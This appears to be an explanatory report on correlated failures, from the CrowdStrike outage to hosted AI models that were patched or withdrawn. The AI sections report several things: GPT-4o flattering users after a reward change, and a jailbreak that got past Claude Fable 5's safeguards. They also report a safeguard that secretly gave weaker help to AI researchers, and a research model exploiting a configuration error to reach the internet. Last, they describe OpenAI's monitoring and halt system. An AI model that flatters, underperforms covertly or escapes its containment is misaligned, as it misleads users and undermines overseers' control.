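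When a named pipe next opened on a customer's machine, the sensor tried to apply the new rule and looked for the twenty-first item in a list of 20. The code did not check whether that item existed, so it read whatever came next in memory (an *out-of-bounds read*) and treated it as the address of a piece of text. Nothing valid was stored at that address. CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to recover from faulty content, but ordinary error handling cannot catch an invalid memory access of this kind in the kernel, and Windows shut down with a blue error screen.

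Several simple precautions would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike could have compared the two numbers when it built the sensor, checked the length of the list before reading from it, or tested the template with a real pattern in each field. It could also have tried the new rules on a few Windows computers, which would very probably have revealed the crash, since it required only the new file and a routine Windows event. According to the preliminary review, the company relied instead on its March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

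### Why 78 minutes became days

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good one 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were switched off or offline for that whole period were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines. The file was released in the early afternoon in Sydney, when workers were at their desks, and just after midnight in New York, when many office computers were off but servers were running.

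Replacing the faulty file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did much less for those that had crashed. The sensor saves its rule files to disk and loads early in start-up, so a crashed computer would restart, read the same file and crash again, usually before it could download the replacement. Some machines did stay up long enough, and Microsoft passed on reports from customers who had succeeded after as many as 15 restarts. Otherwise, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key.

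Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. If each reset took 15 minutes, the work would take 10,000 hours, or more than four days for 100 technicians working around the clock.

CrowdStrike was in most respects ideally placed to correct its mistake. It learned of the defect within about an hour, knew exactly which file was responsible and normally had a direct connection to every machine. But the defect cut that connection, so the correction became something like a car recall, in which a person has to attend to each unit. Unlike in a car recall, the owners did not need to be persuaded to act.

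That probably explains why recovery was still far faster than in any car recall. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages compare the number of sensors online with the number a week or so earlier, so they include machines that never crashed. CrowdStrike does not give the total number of sensors. If it had twice as many Windows sensors as there were crashed machines, 97% online would mean that only 94% of the crashed machines had recovered. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this measure cannot distinguish 99% from a full recovery.

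### Estimates of the cost

The most widely quoted figure for the damage, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) and covers direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against technology failures and monitors the service status of about 6,000 technology companies. It estimated that the outage had disrupted 124 of the 499 companies, and used a model of past outages and company revenue to estimate their losses. It published the result on 24 July, before most of those companies could have added up their losses themselves.

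The $5.4 billion is therefore a modelled estimate, not a sum of losses from companies' accounts. It leaves out smaller firms and others outside the Fortune 500, as well as the knock-on effects on other businesses' customers and suppliers. Healthcare had the largest modelled loss at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the average at $143 million per airline, which implies six airlines. Delta alone has since claimed more than $500 million. If that claim is accurate, either the other five lost an average of about $70 million each or the model's total for airlines was too low.

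Other firms estimated how much insurers would have to pay. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, gave a preliminary worldwide range of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Guy Carpenter produced its own range from the hypothetical disasters in insurers' risk models. It picked those most like this outage, adjusted them for the number of affected machines and how long they were down, and removed costs that arise only from an attack, such as ransom payments. It also quoted an estimate of economic loss, insured or not, by the modelling company Guidewire Cyence.

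| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses, Fortune 500 without Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | Economic loss | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured part of its $5.4 billion | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured losses worldwide | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses worldwide | $0.3 billion to $1 billion |

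The estimates of insured loss roughly agree, but those of total loss do not. Even the top of Cyence's range is well below the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated for a few hundred companies. It seems safe to say that the outage cost billions of dollars, but no one knew the loss precisely enough to justify a figure like $5.4 billion.

All the forecasters expected insurance to cover only a small part of the damage, and Gorelick (2024) reported that the vast majority would be uninsured. On Parametrix's figures, Fortune 500 companies would bear between $4.3 billion and $4.9 billion themselves. Large companies tend to have high deductibles and low limits on this kind of cover. Guy Carpenter points out that business interruption policies also typically pay only after a waiting period of four to 12 hours. A company that recovered before the waiting period ended might therefore have no claim.

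Claims from the CrowdStrike outage have been smaller than CyberCube suggested when it said this could be the largest insured loss in the history of cyber insurance. A year later, people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*. There is no public total of what insurers paid, but a few individual claims have become public through disputes. United Airlines is suing one insurer over a $5 million share of its claim and maintains that the other seven paid their shares, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

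The number of cancelled flights is uncertain. ITPro reports that Delta cancelled 5,000, while CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* puts Delta's total at about 7,000. Guy Carpenter, writing less than two weeks after the outage, counted just over 7,000 cancelled or delayed flights worldwide.

### A count of disrupted hospitals

The most careful measurement of harm is a study of hospitals, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were already scanning US hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks when the outage began. Like the scans for Heartbleed, these scans needed no cooperation from the organisations they measured.

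Every three hours, they counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded. They recorded a disruption if the count differed from the average of the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also contacted the servers that outside programs use to request patient records.

Of 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption just after the faulty update. The address scans alone identified 460 of them, the record servers alone identified 206, and both methods identified the other 93. Because the two methods overlapped little, each probably missed many disruptions.

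The researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 affected services did. They classed 239, or 22%, as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans, reading medical records and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The remaining services, more than half, were either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, while 8% took more than 48 hours. The recovery percentages appear to be based on about 550 services, roughly half the total.

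Some of the disruptions would have happened anyway. The study counted six record server failures on an average day before the outage and 128 on 19 July, so nearly all of those failures were unusual. It gives no such baseline for the address scans, which found most of the hospitals. An outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the central United States on 18 July may also have caused some of the disruptions. Parametrix blames it for a rise in service interruptions among technology companies that day.

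The study could also have missed hospitals because it covered only users of Epic, a widely used medical records system, and its scans could not detect most equipment behind a firewall. The scans also could not show whether patients were harmed. A hospital whose imaging system is down may delay a scan, send the patient elsewhere or use a backup procedure that works well. Tully and colleagues cite evidence that unplanned downtime makes errors more likely, but they did not count errors, injuries or deaths.

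### How a staged rollout works

At the time of the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor's code in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to Rapid Response Content, so customers who had chosen an older sensor version still received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else, provided that version was 7.11 or later.

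After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules in stages too, to groups of machines that engineers call *deployment rings*. After each stage, it collects data from the machines during a waiting period known as bake time. If it finds crashes, slow performance or a surge of false alarms, it rolls the update back.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to the 8.5 million computers in stages of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and the rest, an hour apart, the faulty file would have crashed up to 8,500 machines in the first hour. If CrowdStrike had spotted the problem by then, no more would have crashed. Someone would still have had to repair those machines by hand, but that is a thousandth of the work. However, staging would also delay good updates by three hours for most customers.

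A machine that cannot start cannot send an error report, so the supplier has to compare the number of machines that stop reporting with the number that do so at that hour on an ordinary day. This makes a fault easy to detect when most of the canary group stops reporting at once. It would be much harder to detect an update that crashed one machine in a thousand, since that could look like normal variation.

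A staged rollout also catches a fault only if something in the early rings triggers it. Sensor version 7.11 contained the code that later crashed, but it passed every stage because no rule had yet used field 21. An hour of bake time will also miss slow faults, such as an update that fills a computer's memory over a week.

Even so, staging has an advantage over CrowdStrike's other remedies because it can limit the damage from a fault that nobody has thought of. The company also added a comparison of the two field counts, a check on the length of the list, tests with real patterns in every field, stricter rules in the validator and a trial of each new rule before release. The first two of these deal mainly with errors like the one that had just happened.

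### The case for speed

CrowdStrike sent content to everyone at once because attackers move quickly. It describes Rapid Response Content as a way to respond to new threats "at operational speed". If its analysts see a new technique used against one customer, they can protect the others before the attacker reaches them. Guy Carpenter, writing from an insurer's point of view, warns that delays would weaken detection and leave customers more exposed to flaws that have no patch yet. CyberCube argues that in a widespread attack, organisations that wait to install updates could fare far worse than those that do not.

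This argument is strong for some updates but less convincing for the one that failed. CrowdStrike writes that the purpose of the file was to "gather telemetry on possible novel threat techniques", so it was partly meant to help the company learn about attacks that might exist. Neither post-mortem mentions an attack in progress that the file had to stop, and a few hours' delay would probably have done very little harm. CrowdStrike sent urgent and routine content through the same fast channel, so the routine content carried a risk that only the urgent content could justify. Whether the risk is worth taking for an urgent update depends on how likely the update is to be faulty and how much damage attackers can do before it arrives.

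Customers can now choose when and where they receive new content. A hospital could, for example, update its office computers immediately and those in its operating theatres some hours later. This also makes customers responsible for the delay. CyberCube observed that security suppliers were increasingly reluctant to offer manual updates and that most customers accepted automatic ones unless they pushed back strongly, so it is unclear how many use the new controls.

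### Changes to Windows

Two features of Windows made the faulty file so damaging. Security products ran in the kernel, and a computer that could not start had no way to fetch a repair. Only Microsoft could change these features, though it had not sent the file.

In 2025, Microsoft released a Windows 11 feature called quick machine recovery. It lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start connect to the network from its recovery mode and download a fix. This would have addressed the situation in which the CrowdStrike outage left millions of machines in July 2024. The feature is on by default in the home edition, but organisations have to decide whether to enable it on the machines they manage. A computer that needs a password or certificate to join its network may have trouble connecting from recovery mode.

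Moving security software out of the kernel is slower. In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike wrote that significant work remained before a robust product could do without a kernel driver. In July 2025, Microsoft began a private trial with security companies to run their products as ordinary programs, so that a crash would stop the product but leave Windows running. Microsoft also now requires companies in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the results. CrowdStrike had adopted that practice voluntarily, but the requirement extends it to competitors that have not had an outage.

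### Delta's lawsuit

Delta was disrupted for five days and took longer to recover than other US airlines. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, arguing that sending out the update without staging or even minimal testing was gross negligence, and that installing it on Delta's computers without permission was trespass. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its contract with Delta and state law limited any damages.

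In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Delta's claims to proceed, including gross negligence and computer trespass, but dismissed much of the fraud claim. The judge noted Delta's contention that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. This contention fits CrowdStrike's own technical account, but at this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

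The case has no outcome yet. In its financial report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and ITPro reported that there was no trial date. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, pointing out that other airlines recovered faster. Both CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems and its refusal of their help. If a court agrees, it may have to divide the loss between the faulty update and the slow repair. The US government also investigated Delta's handling of the disruption and closed its inquiry in 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

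Other plaintiffs have been less successful. A federal court dismissed a case brought by airline passengers, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. A judge also dismissed a claim by shareholders, who had accused CrowdStrike of misleading them about its testing. CrowdStrike's direct costs so far look small compared with its customers' losses. It spent $18.1 million on the incident in the quarter to April 2026, after expected insurance payments, and described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial.

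### Later failures at Google and Cloudflare

Google Cloud and Cloudflare have since made similar mistakes with data that reached all their machines at once, and both published detailed accounts of their failures. Google Cloud rents computing services to other businesses, and Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

| Failure | What the company sent out | Hidden fault | Correction |
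|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Rules for detecting attacks | Code read a 21st value from a list of 20 | File replaced in 78 minutes; machines repaired over days |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A usage policy with blank fields | Code could not handle blanks | Feature switched off in about 40 minutes; largest region took nearly three hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized file for detecting bots | Code could not handle more than 200 entries | Good file restored after about three hours |
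| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A setting that disabled a test tool | Code looked for a result that no longer existed | Setting reversed after about 25 minutes |

Google's failure was the closest parallel. In May 2025, Google added code to the system that checks whether each customer request is within its permitted limits. It released the code region by region, as good practice recommends. But the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout, so the staged release never tested it. When such a policy arrived on 12 June with some fields left blank, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region.

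Cloudflare's failure in November began with a change to database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which more than doubled the size of a file listing the features used to recognise automated visitors. The program that read the file stopped working when the number of entries exceeded its limit, and many websites that relied on Cloudflare became unreachable. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and distributes it across its network quickly because, the company explained, operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly. CrowdStrike had used almost the same reasoning.

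Cloudflare's gradual database change made the fault intermittent, which slowed diagnosis. The company was changing the database one part at a time, so for a while the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part it reached. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

The December failure shows the conflict between speed and caution most clearly, because Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers. A serious flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites, had become public, and Cloudflare was adjusting its filters to block attacks that used it. It released the main adjustment gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the change, so staff switched the tool off through a different system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered an old bug and disrupted about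 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. The company had been reviewing that system since the November outage, 17 days earlier. After the December failure, it announced a plan to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software.

Google and Cloudflare recovered within hours because they ran the affected servers themselves and could still reach them, so no customer had to repair anything. A company that hosts an AI model has the same advantage. Recovery was still delayed in Google's largest region. When Google's checking system restarted there, so many copies requested data simultaneously that they overloaded the database, and engineers had to slow the restart. Google has since committed to spreading such data gradually, even where it would prefer every region to have it at once.

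### The updates that worked

Companies write post-mortems almost exclusively about updates that failed. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told the US Congress in September 2024 that the company sent out ten to 12 content updates a day. That is about 4,000 a year, nearly all without incident. Even a complete list of faulty updates would show only the harm they did. To judge whether it was right to send content to everyone immediately, one would also need to know how many attacks the good updates stopped that they would have missed by arriving a few hours later.

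Fast updates could prevent large losses. Guy Carpenter estimates that a ransomware attack directly affecting a widely used operating system could cause insured losses of $600 million to $2 billion, twice its range for the CrowdStrike outage. By that measure, fast updates would break even if their extra speed prevented one such attack for every two outages of this size that they caused. Nobody outside the security companies knows whether fast updates come close to that rate, and the companies may not know either.

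CrowdStrike could find part of the answer in its own records. For each new rule, it could count the attacks that the rule blocked in its first few hours, since a delay might have let them through. Staged rollouts would provide a better test if the company assigned similar machines at random to early and late rings. It could then estimate the harm from waiting by comparing successful attacks on the two rings before the late one received the update. Serious attacks on any one group of machines are rare, so the company would have to combine the results of many updates.

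## Case reports of hosted AI models patched or withdrawn

The provider of a hosted AI model can correct a fault as Google and Cloudflare did, on its own servers and without any work by its users. The smallest change is to edit the *system prompt*, text that the provider places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. A new prompt takes effect with the next request, so a provider can write and deploy one in a single evening. But editing the prompt does not change the model's weights, so the model can still produce what the prompt forbids, and some users will find wording that overrides it.

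Filters take more work. They are usually *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each request or answer and block those that look dangerous. A finished filter acts within the conversation, but the provider first has to train it to recognise the problem, which can take days or weeks. Filters also block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology and spent several weeks narrowing it. Anthropic writes that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

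Account limits change who may use a model, or how much, without changing the model itself. A provider can suspend a customer whose requests look like an attack, or offer a risky model only to organisations it has approved. A suspension can take effect immediately, but the same person may return under another name, and a provider often knows little about its customers beyond an email address and a payment card.

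The provider has to replace the weights to change the model itself. OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT to an earlier version of its model in April 2025, and training a better version generally takes longer. Returning to an earlier version also restores that version's faults, and software that a business has adapted to the newer version may work less well.

The most drastic measure is to switch the model off, as Anthropic did within one evening in June 2026. This stops harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, and it does not affect answers users have already received.

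Users may not notice some of these measures. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the software developer Willison (2026) relays a Wired report about a safeguard in Fable 5. When the model detected a request for help developing cutting-edge language models, it would give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this only in the model's long technical documentation. After an outcry, the company said on 11 June, two days after the launch, that it would make the safeguard visible. The correction was quick, but it depended on someone reading the documentation.

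### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company missed it.

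The way OpenAI trains its chat models partly explains the flattery. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

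The updated model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, including those on behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers who chat with each model before its release, some of whom felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

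OpenAI's A/B test served as a canary group. A small trial would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file, but such a trial can miss flattery because people who enjoy it give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem, so a larger or longer trial might only have made the company more confident.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. There was some reason not to rush, since a rollback also affects every user.

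The episode lasted about four days, from the completed release to the end of the rollback. OpenAI did not act for more than half of that time, although it could have changed the prompt at any moment. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. Users who noticed a difference therefore could not easily trace it to a particular change.

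These dates and explanations come from OpenAI, which had reason to present its response as prompt. But the company also admits that it made a wrong decision and overruled its own testers, which makes its account more credible. OpenAI does not say how many people received harmful advice or how much the new system prompt reduced the flattery. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

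### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, and three days later it switched both off. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending their software.

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and the US government learned of it. Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. In the first call they gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic did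 not agree. At 5:21 that afternoon it received a Commerce Department order under export-control law barring every foreign national from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could see every request to Fable 5 but, like a carmaker that has lost track of its cars' owners, could not tell which users the order covered. It could comply only by withdrawing the model from all its users, whom it numbered in the hundreds of millions. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Its other models stayed available.

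The government saw the jailbreak as a threat to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that officials regarded Amazon's findings as proof of the danger. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. The administration also blamed the company's attitude. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns, and one told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

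Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt nearly all releases across the industry. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect them quickly, so it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and one told Reuters that the government had approved the release beforehand.

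The sides disagreed most sharply about what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business reported that it opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that all of them could produce the same attack code that Fable 5 had written for one of the vulnerabilities. This would mean that the code gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other laboratories could in principle repeat the test. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, noting that defenders used such models every day.

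Even so, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got from the model. It does not rule out that someone else could have used the same technique on another program to get something more dangerous. Anthropic had better evidence about the harm shown so far, while officials were worried about what might follow. How long a model should stay offline in such a case depends on how quickly the provider can investigate and what users lose in the meantime.

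The government first relented on 26 June, when it allowed Mythos 5 to return to what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as it could.

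Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests than before, including some routine programming and debugging. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

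A rate of 99% can sound more reassuring than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic maintains that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a provider can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying. But the 99% applies to one known technique. Nobody can calculate such a rate for undiscovered techniques, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

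It is also unclear how much the filter contributed to the government's decision to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had also offered the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and staff for joint research. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that neither side had explained which changes or assurances were decisive.

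### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

Providers also need to stop models that nobody outside the company is using, because an AI *agent*, a model that runs programs and takes actions by itself, can do damage during training or testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company tries to prevent this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

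The company's answer includes a system called Control Room, which tracks research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the maximum delay at 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it detects a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests computing time, which the model needs for each new piece of output, the servers check its permission and refuse. The delay arises because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking afresh for every request. OpenAI is working to bring the delay close to zero.

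Those 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem, which is when most of the danger may occur. If a monitor needs ten minutes to recognise that an agent is doing something dangerous, the agent can act for 10 minutes and 35 seconds, and an instant halt would shorten that by only about 6%. The halt also doesn't undo earlier actions, and Control Room can't retract a message the agent has sent or delete a file it has copied to another company's computer.

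If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. Engineers call this *failing closed*. It prevents a model or an intruder from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but it also means that one fault can stop all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once. That risk is reasonable when an outage delays only the company's own researchers, but it would be much harder to accept in a service that a hospital relies on.

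The system covers all research on OpenAI's most capable models, and the company is extending it to other research. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services have separate means of taking a model down, so the 35-second figure does not apply to them.

A quick halt may also begin a long interruption. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. It says it has also delayed releases, including that of GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

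### Answers, copies and dependent users

A provider cannot take back answers that its hosted model has already given. The rollback of GPT-4o came too late for anyone who had made a rash decision on its advice in April 2025. If Fable 5 had written a working attack program, the program would have stayed on the user's computer after 12 June. A provider that keeps records of conversations for long enough could find out who received a harmful answer and warn them, which the maker of a downloaded model cannot do. Many customers would prefer that providers not keep records for that long.

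Copies of the model are a larger problem, and making one does not always require stealing the weights. A competitor can collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them, a method called *distillation*. The resulting imitation is partial and usually weaker, but the provider cannot patch or withdraw it. Other developers may also reach similar abilities independently. The security experts who wrote to the government about Fable 5 said that Chinese models with released weights were only months behind the best American ones. If they are right, withdrawing a model only delays when its abilities become available elsewhere.

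Withdrawal also takes a useful product away from people who have done nothing wrong and had no say in the decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and some users still objected. Their attachment makes excessive agreeableness unusually hard to correct, because the trait OpenAI had tried to reduce in April 2025 was close to what some people valued in the model.

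The loss of Fable 5 was more abrupt. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Both were making a political case, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But a hospital that has tested one model cannot assume another will behave the same way. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to include the sudden loss of an AI model in their emergency plans, according to Bracy.

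Such withdrawals may weaken the provider's control in the long run, because customers who fear losing a hosted model have a reason to download one that nobody else can switch off. The European Commission had already proposed measures in early June to strengthen Europe's own AI, cloud services and open-source software, and the order gave supporters of that policy an example to cite. It is unknown whether many customers moved to downloaded models because of the order.

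### Faults that reach many users together

The providers' own incident reports describe many correlated failures. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 a configuration change with an unexpected type of data disrupted logins and conversations for ChatGPT users on every plan. Repeated attempts to connect then overloaded other systems and slowed recovery in one region, much as the restarting programs had done at Google. On 25 July, according to OpenAI (2026), another such change disrupted ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the service that other companies build on at the same time.

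Other faults leave the service running but make the answers worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three separate changes. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It then introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a long break, so the model continued without a record of why it had acted as it did. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages.

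| Start | Change | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | New serving software for Claude Opus 4.1 | Worse answers to some requests | 56.5 hours |
| 14 January 2026 | Deployment that reduced capacity | Errors in two Claude models | About 4 hours |
| 3 February 2026 | Setting with an unexpected data type | ChatGPT logins and conversations failed | About 3 hours |
| 4 March 2026 | Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | Less capable answers | 34 days |
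| 26 March 2026 | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | Forgetful, repetitive work | 15 days |
| 16 April 2026 | Length limit in the system prompt | Somewhat worse code | 4 days |
| 14 July 2026 | Traffic sent to too few servers | Errors in ChatGPT on the web | 40 minutes |
| 25 July 2026 | Incompatible setting | Errors across OpenAI's products | 51 minutes, then 34 |

The faults that stopped a service lasted minutes or hours, while those that lowered its quality lasted days or weeks. GPT-4o's four days of flattery fit this pattern. Engineers can reverse either kind of fault quickly once they identify the cause, but a slightly worse answer is harder to notice than a failed login. The difference in duration is probably greater than the table shows, because companies cannot report a decline in quality that nobody has noticed.

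Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff were not all using the same version of the tool as the public, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem with the line in the system prompt. The company found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

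Fortune (2026) reported that some users had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions and that an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic had told users about the lower reasoning setting and let them change it back, but most kept the default. The company eventually restored the higher setting for everyone.

Some faults affect only some users. The Claude Code changes did not affect businesses that called the models directly. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults reduced the quality of several Claude models, but InfoQ (2025) reported that one of them affected only 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. Anthropic runs its models on several types of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms on different systems. These differences limited the damage but made the cause harder to find, as Cloudflare's gradual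 database change had done. Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models are often unfounded, which gives a provider some reason to doubt them even when they are true.

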